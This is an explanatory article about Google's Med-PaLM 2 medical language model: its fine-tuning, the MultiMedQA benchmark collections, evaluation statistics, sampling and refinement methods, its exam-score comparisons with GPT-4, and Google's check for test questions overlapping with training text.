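# Med-PaLM 2 and the evaluation of medical language models on clinical questions and medical images

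## What Med-PaLM 2 is and how medical AI is scored

Med-PaLM 2 is a large language model (LLM) that Google adapted to answer medical questions. An LLM is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue text, which also enables it to answer questions; ChatGPT runs on one. Google announced Med-PaLM 2 on 14 March 2023, and the model became known for picking the right option on 86.5% of a set of questions in the style of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the exam that doctors take to practise in the US.

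The wording of Google's announcement helped the news spread. In *Our latest health AI research updates*, Matias and Corrado (2023) wrote for Google that the model performed at an "expert" doctor level on medical exam questions. Google put the pass mark at about 60%, which no AI system had reached until the model's predecessor did a few months earlier. In July, Shin's (2023) *Google wants its A.I. to transform health care next* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Google had been testing the model since April. The headline of Shin's article referred to a partnership with the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group. Google Research's project page, *Med-PaLM*, also describes research on extending the model to images such as chest X-rays and mammograms.

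### From Med-PaLM to Med-PaLM 2

Training an LLM starts with cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The program repeatedly predicts the next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the program's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more probable. PaLM, the Google model from which Med-PaLM was derived, has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of web pages, books, Wikipedia, news, computer code and social media conversations. Anything it can reproduce about medicine at this stage comes from the medical writing in that text.

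Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Google had already fine-tuned PaLM on a wide collection of tasks phrased as instructions, and called the result Flan-PaLM. In December 2022, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (Singhal, Azizi et al., 2022) introduced Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine. The team left Flan-PaLM's 540 billion parameters unchanged and trained only a "soft prompt", a block of 100 lists of numbers that the system places in front of every question. The lists contained 1.84 million adjustable numbers in total, which the team trained on a small set of examples that a panel of clinicians had helped to prepare. This improved the model's written answers to patients' questions, as intended, but the team still judged them inferior to clinicians' answers.

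Sources give two different exam scores for Med-PaLM. Google Research's page gives 67.6%, but that is the score of Flan-PaLM, the general-purpose model, before any medical adaptation. The other score, 67.2%, appears in an appendix to the December 2022 paper, where Singhal and colleagues describe a preliminary version with a soft prompt trained on exam questions. The difference is trivial, which suggests that this kind of medical tuning did almost nothing for exam performance.

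Med-PaLM 2 followed quickly, built on a newer general model, PaLM 2. Google announced it in March 2023 with an exam score of 85%. On 13 April, Google offered limited access to selected customers of Google Cloud, its business computing arm (Gupta and Waldron, 2023, *A responsible path to generative AI in healthcare*). In May, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) reported the 86.5% score in *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, a preprint, which is a paper posted before a journal has reviewed it. *Nature* published the paper on the first Med-PaLM in July 2023. *Nature Medicine* published the Med-PaLM 2 paper on 8 January 2025, almost 22 months after the announcement (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2025, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*). It had the same headline score and an added study of questions from hospital doctors.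 Google had meanwhile made Med-PaLM 2 one of the models behind MedLM, a product line for healthcare companies, and the researchers remarked on how far other models had advanced.

### The questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases with reference answers that researchers use to score models. Because the questions stay the same, anyone can compare a new model with an old one. Google's medical benchmark, MultiMedQA, combines seven English-language collections. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023) took six existing collections and added one of their own in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, the journal version of the Med-PaLM paper.

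| Collection | Where the questions come from | Form of the answer | Test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | US licensing exam and practice tests | One of four options | 1,273 |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance exams for specialist training | One of four options | 4,183 |
| PubMedQA | Titles of medical research papers | Yes, no or maybe | 500 |
| MMLU clinical topics | Exams in six medical and biological subjects | One of four options | 1,089 |
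| HealthSearchQA | Common health questions from a search engine | Free text | 3,173 |
| LiveQA | The public's questions to the US National Library of Medicine | Free text | 104 |
| MedicationQA | The public's questions about medicines | Free text | 674 |

MedQA supplies the famous score. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered its questions from real and mock exams that were free to read online. They shuffled the options and deleted one wrong option at random from each US question, leaving four, so that blind guessing earns about 25%. Some of the questions ask for a single fact. Others open with a vignette, a short description of a patient, and then ask for the likeliest diagnosis, the best treatment or the mechanism behind the illness. The following question, invented for illustration, is of the vignette kind:

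> A 34-year-old woman has had palpitations for three months. She has lost 5 kg despite a good appetite and cannot bear warm rooms. Her pulse is 112 per minute, her eyes protrude slightly, and her thyroid gland is evenly enlarged and not tender. Blood tests show a high level of thyroid hormone and a very low level of thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH). What is the most likely cause?
>
> (A) Antibodies that stimulate the TSH receptor
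> (B) Lack of iodine in the diet
> (C) A pituitary tumour that produces TSH
> (D) A viral inflammation of the thyroid

The answer is A. To reach it, the test-taker has to recognise Graves' disease from the description, which never names it, and then recall what causes it. The low TSH rules out the tumour, and the eyes and the painless gland count against a virus. A textbook contains everything needed. Jin and colleagues had two medically qualified experts check 100 of the US questions in their own collection against 18 standard textbooks, and the books held enough evidence to answer 88% of the questions.

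*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) draws its questions from AIIMS PG and NEET PG, two exams that Indian medical graduates sit to enter postgraduate training. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 tokens, against about 117 in the US set, so most are too short to describe a patient's case. A typical one asks which ultrasound finding is most strongly linked to an abnormal number of chromosomes. Pal and colleagues excluded every question that depended on an image or a table. Google used 4,183 MedMCQA questions for Med-PaLM 2, the same number as in the collection's development set, which comes from NEET PG. The AIIMS questions form a separate test set of 6,150.

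*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) tests how well a model reads medical research. Its questions are the titles of papers, such as whether giving statins before heart bypass surgery reduces irregular heartbeat afterwards. The model is given the title and the abstract without its conclusion, and must answer yes, no or maybe. Two medical students labelled 1,000 of these items, one with the conclusion and one without, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The student without the conclusion matched the final labels 78% of the time, so a perfect score may mean little here. A program that always answered yes would score 55% on the labelled items, which is better than random guessing.

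*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, a test of general-purpose models that covers 57 subjects. For the clinical topics, Google chose anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. The questions vary in quality. One sample item under "college medicine" asks for the main factors in sporting success, with options about diet, motivation, coaching and the innate capacity to respond to training. Each topic also has few questions, from 100 in genetics to 272 in professional medicine.

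The three remaining collections hold questions from people who are not doctors. For HealthSearchQA, the Google team fed names of conditions and symptoms into a search engine and kept the common questions that it offered in return, such as "Is blood in phlegm serious?" LiveQA takes its name from a 2017 competition, which Ben Abacha, Agichtein and colleagues, in *Overview of the Medical Question Answering Task at TREC 2017 LiveQA*, describe; its questions are ones that members of the public had sent to the National Library of Medicine. MedicationQA covers drugs, for example what Valium does to the brain. An invented question in the manner of LiveQA might run:

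> My mother takes tablets for an overactive thyroid. Since yesterday she has had a sore throat and a fever. Is it just a cold?

The mother probably does have a cold, but the usual drugs for an overactive thyroid can, in rare cases, wipe out the white blood cells that fight infection, and a sore throat with fever can be the first sign. A good reply has to mention this risk unprompted and say that she needs an urgent blood test, in words that a worried son or daughter can act on. Because the question has no answer options, a computer can't mark the reply by matching letters. LiveQA and MedicationQA include reference answers, but Singhal and colleagues set these aside because many came from librarians or automated tools, and asked clinicians to write new ones for a sample of the questions.

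Researchers still use these collections. *MedMASLab* (2026), a framework for testing medical AI programs that work together, includes MedQA's US questions. *SEMA-RAG* (2026), a system that looks up documents before it answers, uses MedMCQA, PubMedQA and the MMLU topics. Its version of PubMedQA withholds the summary of the paper each question is based on, so the system must find the evidence itself. This version has nearly the same name as the one Med-PaLM 2 was tested on, but it is harder, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

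### The measures

For multiple-choice questions the usual measure is accuracy, the share of all answers that are right. Tests that look for a disease need more than that. Suppose a program examines 100 invented patients, 20 of whom have the disease:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags the patient | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Program clears the patient | 4 | 72 | 76 |
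| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The program is right about 16 + 72 = 88 of the 100 patients, so its accuracy is 88%. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well a program detects disease, because a program that cleared everybody would still reach 80%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the program flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 72 of 80, or 90%. A program that cleared everybody would have a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

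F1 is a single score from 0 to 1 that combines how much of the disease a program catches with how many of its alarms are right. The first part is the sensitivity, 0.80. The second, which statisticians call precision, is 16 correct flags out of 24, or 0.67. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum:

F1 = 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) ≈ 0.73

F1 depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same program, with the same sensitivity and specificity, screens 1,000 people of whom only 5 are ill, it will catch 4 of the 5 and raise about 100 false alarms. Its F1 will drop to about 0.07.

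Many programs give each patient a score instead of a yes or no, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which a patient is flagged. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also flags more healthy people. The AUC (area under the curve) measures performance without relying on a single cut-off. It is the chance that a random ill patient scores higher than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The 20 ill and 80 healthy patients form 1,600 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If the ill patient scores higher in 1,440 of them, the AUC is 0.90. A hospital still has to choose a cut-off before it can use the program, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the chosen cut-off is a good one.

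All of these are estimates from a limited number of cases, and a confidence interval shows how much chance could have moved them. Researchers usually report the 95% interval, which they calculate by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For an accuracy *p* on *n* cases, a common approximation is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 88 right out of 100, this gives an interval of roughly 82% to 94%. On a test as long as MedQA, which has 1,273 questions, the same accuracy would have a margin of under two points either way. On the 100 genetics questions in MMLU, the margin is again six points, so a lead of two or three points could easily be luck. The interval accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, so even a narrow one does not show that the test asks the right kind of questions.

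### Three claims about a medical model

People who praise a medical LLM may be claiming that it knows medical facts, that it gives good answers, or that its use improves care. The thyroid examples show how much these claims differ. A model that picks option A has matched a description to a disease and the disease to its cause. That is evidence of medical knowledge, in the modest sense that the model reliably produces the right fact when an examiner has provided the clues. Benchmarks such as MedQA measure this knowledge fairly directly, and Singhal and colleagues describe them in the 2025 paper as a measure of the knowledge a model encodes.

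The same model might still tell the worried family to try honey and rest. Human judges have to read its answers to decide whether they are correct, complete, safe and clear to the person who asked. In the Google post that announced the "expert" score, Matias and Corrado also reported "significant gaps" in how the model answered medical questions. A month later, Gupta and Waldron described the performance as that of an "expert" test-taker, which is closer to what the exam had measured than "expert" doctor.

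Even a good answer may change nothing. The family may not ask the model, may not mention the tablets, or may not believe the reply, or the clinic may be closed. A doctor using the model might have ordered the blood test without it. To find out whether care improves, researchers have to compare patients or doctors who use the model with others who don't. In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues left testing Med-PaLM 2 as an aid in real clinical work to future research.

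## How Med-PaLM 2 was trained and produces an answer

The name Med-PaLM 2 refers to both a trained model and several ways of asking it questions. The model could generate 44 answers to an exam question before a vote determined the final one, but it wrote a single answer to a patient's question.

### The base model and the fine-tuning

Med-PaLM 2 is built on PaLM 2. According to Singhal and colleagues, Google improved on PaLM mainly by balancing the model's size against the amount of training text to make the best use of a given amount of computing, changing the mixture of training texts, and changing the training objective, which is the prediction task used to train the model.

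Med-PaLM's developers had trained only a soft prompt. This time they adjusted the model itself, an approach that *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a Microsoft paper on a rival method, describes as full fine-tuning. The examples came from the training portions of five of the seven MultiMedQA collections, in proportions that Singhal and colleagues listed in the 2023 preprint:

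| Collection | Training examples | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 10,178 | 37.5% |
| MedMCQA | 182,822 | 37.5% |
| HealthSearchQA | 45 | 17.6% |
| LiveQA | 10 | 3.9% |
| MedicationQA | 9 | 3.5% |

The 193,000 exam questions make up three quarters of the training mixture, and 64 consumer questions with written answers make up the rest. Each consumer question therefore appears in training about 100 times as often as a given MedQA question and about 1,900 times as often as a given MedMCQA question. The researchers first set each collection's share in proportion to its size, then raised the shares of collections with more high-quality, varied examples. They also checked the mixture on validation questions, which developers keep out of training for such decisions. These were all multiple-choice, so this check could not measure whether 64 written answers were enough. The mixture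 included no questions from PubMedQA or MMLU.

The model trained on this mixture is the "unified" Med-PaLM 2, and the plain name normally refers to it. The team also made a variant just for exams. Singhal and colleagues write in the methods section of their 2025 paper that they tuned this variant exclusively on multiple-choice questions, while in the results section they write that they tuned it only on MedQA. The variant achieved the headline score of 86.5%, but physicians rated written answers from the unified model, which scored 85.4%.

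### Examples and explanations

After training, the researchers could influence the final answer only by changing the prompt (the text that the model receives and continues) or by processing the model's outputs. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the term "test-time strategies" for methods that sample, combine or refine outputs without changing the model's parameters.

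To see how they work, take the woman on thyroid tablets whose child asked whether her sore throat was just a cold. An examiner could turn her case into this invented question:

> A 58-year-old woman started taking methimazole for an overactive thyroid six weeks ago. Since yesterday she has had a sore throat and a temperature of 38.9 °C. Her throat is red. Which test is most urgent?
>
> (A) Rapid test for streptococcus
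> (B) White blood cell count
> (C) Test for glandular fever
> (D) Thyroid hormone level

The answer is B, because of the drug's rare effect on white blood cells.

In few-shot prompting, the prompt starts with a few solved examples, five for MedQA, and ends with the new question. The examples show the model what form its answer should take, which for MedQA is a single letter.

Chain-of-thought prompting adds an explanation to each example, between the question and the answer letter. The model then writes its own explanation before it answers. Every new token depends on the text before it, so the explanation affects the choice of letter. If the explanation includes what methimazole can do to white blood cells, B becomes much more probable than if it covers only sore throats.

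The MedQA examples are of mixed quality. Each explanation begins with a statement about referring to "authoritative sources as needed", but the model has no sources to consult. In one example, a recently widowed woman has begun to recheck her door locks five times and count out sheets of toilet paper. These rituals suggest obsessive-compulsive disorder, which doctors treat with drugs that act on serotonin. The example gives the correct answer, but its reasoning is poor because it bases the choice of serotonin on mood, appetite and sleep rather than on the rituals.

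Explanations alone don't necessarily improve a model's answers. In Google's earlier tests of Flan-PaLM, they didn't change the MedQA score, but the score rose when the researchers sampled several explanations and chose the most common answer.

### Self-consistency: eleven samples and a vote

The model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program can sample by drawing one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with original probability *p* gets a new probability proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). With *T* = 0.7, which Singhal and colleagues used for the first Med-PaLM, two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% move to about 88% and 12%. At temperature 0, the program always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should give the same text. At higher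 temperatures, a one-word difference early in two explanations can make the rest of them differ too.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling *m* explanations, each with a final answer *a*ᵢ, and choosing

*â* = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*), for *i* = 1, …, *m*

The term 1(*a*ᵢ = *a*) equals 1 if sample *i* gave answer *a* and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for *a*, regardless of the explanations in the samples. The "arg max" picks the answer with the most votes. Med-PaLM 2 used *m* = 11 samples. If seven samples for the thyroid question end in B, three in A and one in C, the output is B.

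Wang and colleagues reasoned that several correct lines of reasoning often lead to the same right answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. On a set of school maths problems, choosing the most common answer among 40 samples raised PaLM's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each answer by the probability that the model assigned to the whole output, adjusted for length, made almost no difference, because the model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions.

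However, samples can also agree on the same wrong answer. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves that, as the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is B, and each sample has a 60% chance of ending in B and a 40% chance of ending in A. A vote of 11 samples picks B about 75% of the time, and a vote of 101 picks it about 98% of the time. If the chances are reversed, the vote picks B about 25% of the time with 11 samples and about 2% with 101.

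### Ensemble refinement

Google's team developed ensemble refinement to use the explanations that are discarded in a vote. It starts with the same 11 samples. The program then pastes them into a new prompt with the question, and the model writes a new explanation and answer. The program repeats this second stage 33 times and takes the most common refined answer as the final one.

The prompt in the 2023 preprint presents the drafts as students' work, with a warning that some may be incorrect and the instruction "do not repeat wrong reasoning". In the accompanying example, chemotherapy for bladder cancer has affected a man's hearing, and the question is how the drug attacks the cancer. Eight of the 11 drafts mention the right mechanism, cross-linking of DNA. Two mention only damage to DNA, and one mentions free radicals, one of the wrong options. The drafts appear without their final answer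 letters, so the model cannot simply count them.

Refinement can produce the correct answer when a simple vote among the drafts would not. Suppose six draft answers to the thyroid question end in A, four in B and one in C, so a simple vote returns A. The six drafts for A discuss only throat infections, while the four for B mention the danger of methimazole, which no other draft contradicts. The model can use that fact in all 33 refined answers. If 24 of them end in B, the method returns B, the correct answer.

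If none of the 11 drafts mentions the drug, and nine end in A and two in C, then each of the 33 refined answers starts from a prompt with 11 passages about throat infections. Perhaps 30 of the refined answers end in A. Because all 33 rest on the same drafts, their agreement is weak evidence that A is right.

Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, measured both effects with a small model on competition maths. The model received four drafts and produced one refined answer, which Farmanfarmaian compared with a vote and with a new attempt that did not use the drafts:

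| Correct drafts among the four | Vote | Refined answer | New attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.5% | 27.7% |
| One | 15.6% | 67.2% | 43.0% |
| Two or more | 96.0% | 88.7% | 59.7% |

When one draft was correct, refinement did much better than the vote. When no draft was correct, the model did better if it never saw the drafts. In that case, 85–89% of the wrong answers from refinement matched an answer in the drafts, compared with 37–51% of the wrong answers from new attempts. The vote's lead in the bottom row could be due to chance. These results come from one model with four drafts and no second vote, so the percentages don't carry over to Med-PaLM 2, but I see no reason why a medical model wouldn't have the same problem.

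Training can make a model better at combining drafts. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) gave a small model eight draft answers to each problem from four maths competitions. When the model was only prompted to combine them, its answers were roughly as accurate as a majority vote among the drafts. After training that rewarded correct combined answers, it beat the vote on all four competitions, including one from 2025 where it scored 50.0% against 45.9%. Med-PaLM 2 relied on a prompt to combine its drafts, and this refinement step gained less than two points over the vote on MedQA.

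Another option is to use other models, which may not make the same errors. In *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (2026), several models review one another's reasoning on medical questions, and this consistently beat a majority vote. Merely asking a model to reconsider seems to have little effect. *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination* asked four chatbots "Are you sure?" after each of 376 questions, and they changed 4–8% of their answers. Accuracy fell slightly for three of them and rose slightly for the fourth.

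### What refinement costs

Ensemble refinement takes 11 + 33 = 44 generations per question. For the 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set, that makes

1,273 × 44 = 56,012

generations, against 14,003 for self-consistency and 1,273 for a single attempt. All the multiple-choice sets together need about 310,000. By comparison, *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) reports 35,644 results from the main run of a study that put the whole MedQA test to 28 model configurations. Counting generations also understates the cost of refinement, since each second-stage prompt has to hold 11 explanations.

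Nori and colleagues beat Med-PaLM 2's score using the general-purpose model GPT-4 and about a tenth as many model calls. The later paper *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the amount of computation such methods need as a major difficulty and mentions a simple way to reduce it, which is to stop sampling once enough answers agree. For example, six matching answers are enough to decide a vote of 11.

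### Chain of retrieval

None of these methods gives the model information from outside. For difficult questions from hospital doctors, Singhal and colleagues added a web search in the 2025 paper. Suppose a doctor asks whether monthly blood counts protect patients who start methimazole. The procedure, which the team named chain of retrieval, has six steps:

1. The model drafts an answer from a prompt without examples. The draft might state that monthly counts catch most cases in time.
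2. The model splits the draft into separate claims that a search could check.
3. It writes search queries for those claims.
4. Google Search returns relevant studies and websites.
5. The model summarises each document separately.
6. It writes the final answer from the question and the summaries.

The last prompt leaves out the draft from step 1 because the team found that the model otherwise tended to anchor on its first, unsupported answer. If the documents report that white cells can disappear within days, between two monthly counts, the final answer should reflect that, but a confident draft that contradicts the documents would make this less likely. Ensemble refinement instead keeps the drafts in the prompt, which makes sense only if some of them contain useful material.

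The draft still has some influence when it is left out, because its claims determine the searches. If the draft never mentions white blood cells, the model may never search for them. The procedure takes four generations plus one for each document, so ten documents would require 14. The researchers did not train the model on the individual steps.

### Which method served which test

| Test | Version of Med-PaLM 2 | Method | Generations per question |
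|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice sets, main comparison | Unified | Few-shot, self-consistency and ensemble refinement | 1, 11 and 44 |
| MedQA, 86.5% score | Exam variant | Best result across prompting methods | Depends on method |
| PubMedQA, best score | Unified | Few-shot examples without explanations, then a vote | 11 |
| Patients' and adversarial questions | Unified | One answer at temperature 0 | 1 |
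| Hospital doctors' questions | Unified | Chain of retrieval | 4, plus 1 per document |

The standard methods had done poorly on PubMedQA, so Singhal and colleagues tried other prompts on its development questions. The best one included three examples, drawn at random from the training set for each new question, and clearer instructions on when to answer "maybe".

The team wrote or collected adversarial questions to provoke harmful or biased answers. For these and for patients' questions, the team prompted the model to give "useful, complete, and scientifically-grounded answers" and included no examples. The prompt for the adversarial questions also included an explicit instruction to avoid bias by race, gender and location, so the results on those questions reflect that reminder. The team gave Med-PaLM the same prompts, which keeps the comparison with Med-PaLM 2 fair.

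Ensemble refinement could in principle improve written answers too, since the model can combine drafts even when a program can't tally them as votes. The team used it only for multiple-choice questions because of the computation it requires. The physicians who rated answers to patients' questions therefore judged a single attempt, made without search, voting or revision. If that attempt had left out the thyroid tablets, there was no later step that could have added them.

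## Scores on medical exam questions

Google could use all its sampling and voting methods on multiple-choice questions, and with them Med-PaLM 2 scored about as well as the strongest general-purpose model of spring 2023. In the 2025 paper, Singhal and colleagues compare it with Flan-PaLM and two versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model. Here "GPT-4" means the version OpenAI released, and "GPT-4-base" means a version without the alignment training done before release. The scores for both come from *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). The tables below give the percentage of correct answers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, first for the three medical collections and then for the six MMLU topics.

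| Model | MedQA | PubMedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, best | 67.6 (65.0–70.2) | 79.0 (75.2–82.5) | 57.6 (56.1–59.1) |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 85.4 (83.3–87.3) | 75.0 (71.0–78.7) | 72.3 (70.9–73.6) |
| Med-PaLM 2, best | 86.5 (84.5–88.3) | 81.8 (78.1–85.1) | 72.3 (70.9–73.6) |
| GPT-4 | 81.4 (79.1–83.5) | 75.2 (71.2–78.9) | 72.4 (71.0–73.7) |
| GPT-4-base | 86.1 (84.1–88.0) | 80.4 (76.6–83.8) | 73.7 (72.3–75.0) |

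| Model | Clinical knowledge | Medical genetics | Anatomy | Professional medicine | College biology | College medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, best | 80.4 (75.1–85.0) | 75.0 (65.3–83.1) | 63.7 (55.0–71.8) | 83.8 (78.9–88.0) | 88.9 (82.6–93.5) | 76.3 (69.3–82.4) |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 88.7 (84.2–92.2) | 92.0 (84.8–96.5) | 84.4 (77.2–90.1) | 92.3 (88.4–95.2) | 95.8 (91.2–98.5) | 83.2 (76.8–88.5) |
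| Med-PaLM 2, best | 88.7 (84.2–92.2) | 92.0 (84.8–96.5) | 84.4 (77.2–90.1) | 95.2 (92.0–97.4) | 95.8 (91.2–98.5) | 83.2 (76.8–88.5) |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 (81.7–90.3) | 92.0 (84.8–96.5) | 80.0 (72.3–86.4) | 93.8 (90.2–96.3) | 95.1 (90.2–98.0) | 76.9 (69.9–82.9) |
| GPT-4-base | 88.7 (84.2–92.2) | 97.0 (91.5–99.4) | 85.2 (78.1–90.7) | 93.8 (90.2–96.3) | 97.2 (93.0–99.2) | 80.9 (74.3–86.5) |

The exam variant of Med-PaLM 2 scored 86.5%, and the unified model scored 85.4%. Google published the higher score alongside physicians' ratings, but the physicians rated the unified model. The gap between the two versions is 14 questions, too small to indicate much difference in medical knowledge. However, GPT-4-base scored between them, so whether Med-PaLM 2 ranks above it depends on the version.

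### A lead of five questions

For 86.5% on 1,273 questions, the usual approximation gives a margin of

1.96 × √(0.865 × 0.135 / 1,273) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 points either way. The lead over GPT-4-base is 0.4 points. In whole questions, the exam variant got 1,101 right and GPT-4-base got 1,096.

Both models answered the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong can show which is better. Med-PaLM 2's net lead of five would be the strongest evidence in its favour if there were exactly five such questions and it got them all right. But if the models were equally good, one of them would get all five right about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)⁵), which misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. There were almost certainly many more such questions, which makes a net lead of five even more likely to occur by chance.

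GPT-4-base's leads are no more reliable. Its five-point lead in medical genetics amounts to five questions, because that set has only 100. The gap between the unified Med-PaLM 2 and the released GPT-4 on MedQA is more reliable, at 4.0 points or about 51 questions, but the two models did not answer under the same conditions.

### The best of several methods

The scores of both GPT-4 versions come from one method, a prompt with five solved examples. Med-PaLM 2's "best" row shows the highest score from any method that Google tried. In the 2023 preprint, Singhal and colleagues break the unified model's scores down by method:

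| Question set | Few-shot examples only | Explanations and a vote | Ensemble refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 79.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
| PubMedQA | 79.2 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| MedMCQA | 71.3 | 71.5 | 72.3 |
| Clinical knowledge | 88.3 | 88.3 | 88.7 |
| Medical genetics | 90.0 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| Anatomy | 77.8 | 80.0 | 84.4 |
| Professional medicine | 95.2 | 93.4 | 92.3 |
| College biology | 94.4 | 95.1 | 95.8 |
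| College medicine | 80.9 | 81.5 | 83.2 |

The column with only few-shot examples most closely matches GPT-4's conditions. In that column, Med-PaLM 2 scored 79.7% on MedQA, slightly below the released GPT-4 and 6.4 points, or about 80 questions, below GPT-4-base. It caught up by generating 44 outputs per question. This is a legitimate way to use a model, but GPT-4-base was not run this way in the comparison and might also have improved.

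The "best" row also changes method between question sets. It uses the exam variant for MedQA, a specially written prompt with a vote for PubMedQA, plain examples for professional medicine and ensemble refinement for the other six sets. In this row, Med-PaLM 2 beats GPT-4-base on four of the nine sets and ties on one. With ensemble refinement on all nine, it wins only college medicine, ties on clinical knowledge and trails on the other seven. Singhal and colleagues include the tie when they credit Med-PaLM 2 with the best result on three of the six MMLU topics.

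The highest of several scores also tends to be a lucky one. Suppose three methods each have a true accuracy of 85%. On 1,273 questions, chance typically moves a score by about one point. If the three scores varied independently, the highest would be about 0.8 points too high on average. The real effect is smaller because methods that answer the same questions tend to score high or low together, but the lead in question is only 0.4 points. Developers can avoid this problem by choosing a method on separate validation questions and running only that one on the test. Google did use the development questions for its PubMedQA prompt.

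Scores on PubMedQA varied with the method used to get answers from the model. Singhal and colleagues attributed the weak score of 75.0% to the lack of PubMedQA examples in the fine-tuning data. But the same model reached 79.2% when it answered without writing an explanation, so the method accounts for at least four points. The special prompt raised the score to 79.8% for a single answer and 81.8% with a vote.

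Singhal and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from that last figure. The test has only 500 questions, and they attribute most of the remaining errors of strong models to label noise, meaning reference answers that are wrong or arbitrary, citing the human score of 78.0%. When people who read the same abstract disagree about "yes" and "maybe", a model that gains another two points may just be better at predicting the labellers' choices.

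### Google's search for copied questions

MedQA's questions were all free to read online before Google trained PaLM 2. A model trained on text that includes a test question, perhaps with its answer, may reproduce the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call the presence of test questions in training text overlap, or contamination. Google could search PaLM 2's training text for these questions.

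The team counted a question as overlapping if its entire text, or at least 512 consecutive characters of it, appeared in any training document. They left the answer options out of the search because websites order and format them differently, so including them would miss many copies. They then repeated the search with the minimum match lowered to 120 characters.

| Question set | Overlapping, 512 characters | Accuracy without / with overlap | Overlapping, 120 characters | Accuracy without / with overlap |
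|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 12 of 1,273 | 85.3 / 91.7 | 142 | 85.3 / 85.9 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 500 | 74.1 / 66.7 | 67 | 74.1 / 73.1 |
| MedMCQA | 893 of 4,183 | 70.5 / 75.0 | 1,021 | 70.5 / 74.4 |
| Clinical knowledge | 55 of 265 | 88.6 / 87.3 | 56 | 88.5 / 87.5 |
| Medical genetics | 48 of 100 | 92.3 / 91.7 | 56 | 93.2 / 91.1 |
| Anatomy | 37 of 135 | 82.7 / 89.2 | 39 | 82.3 / 89.7 |
| Professional medicine | 79 of 272 | 89.1 / 92.4 | 149 | 84.6 / 94.6 |
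| College biology | 60 of 144 | 95.2 / 96.7 | 69 | 94.7 / 97.1 |
| College medicine | 47 of 173 | 78.6 / 91.5 | 70 | 79.6 / 85.7 |

The MedQA result is reassuring because removing the 12 overlapping questions, 11 of which Med-PaLM 2 answered correctly, lowers its score by only a tenth of a point. Removing the 142 questions that overlap under the stricter rule changes the score by no more than that.

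On MedMCQA, more than a fifth of the questions overlapped with the training data, and the model scored 4.6 points higher on these than on the rest (confidence interval 1.3 to 7.7). This was the only significant difference under the 512-character rule. If the overlap caused the entire difference, it would have raised the total score by about one point.

Singhal and colleagues write that the 120-character search also found a significant difference on just one set, but their figures show two, with gaps of 4.0 points (0.8 to 7.0) on MedMCQA and 10.1 points (2.9 to 18.0) on professional medicine. The professional medicine gap is harder to dismiss than the text suggests, since more than half of that set overlapped.

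Question length explains part of the pattern. Many MedMCQA questions are shorter than 120 characters, so lowering the limit from 512 to 120 changes little. A short question can also appear in a textbook or quiz by coincidence. MedQA's vignettes are much longer. Under the 512-character rule, a web page counted only if it reproduced most of a vignette exactly, so a copy with the patient's age changed halfway through could be missed. The 120-character rule catches more edited copies, but it can also flag a stock sentence that many vignettes share.

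The search could not show whether the correct answer appeared next to a copied question. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this and add that counting only questions copied with their answers would lower the overlap but might reveal larger gains. Comparing the two groups is also unreliable because widely copied questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

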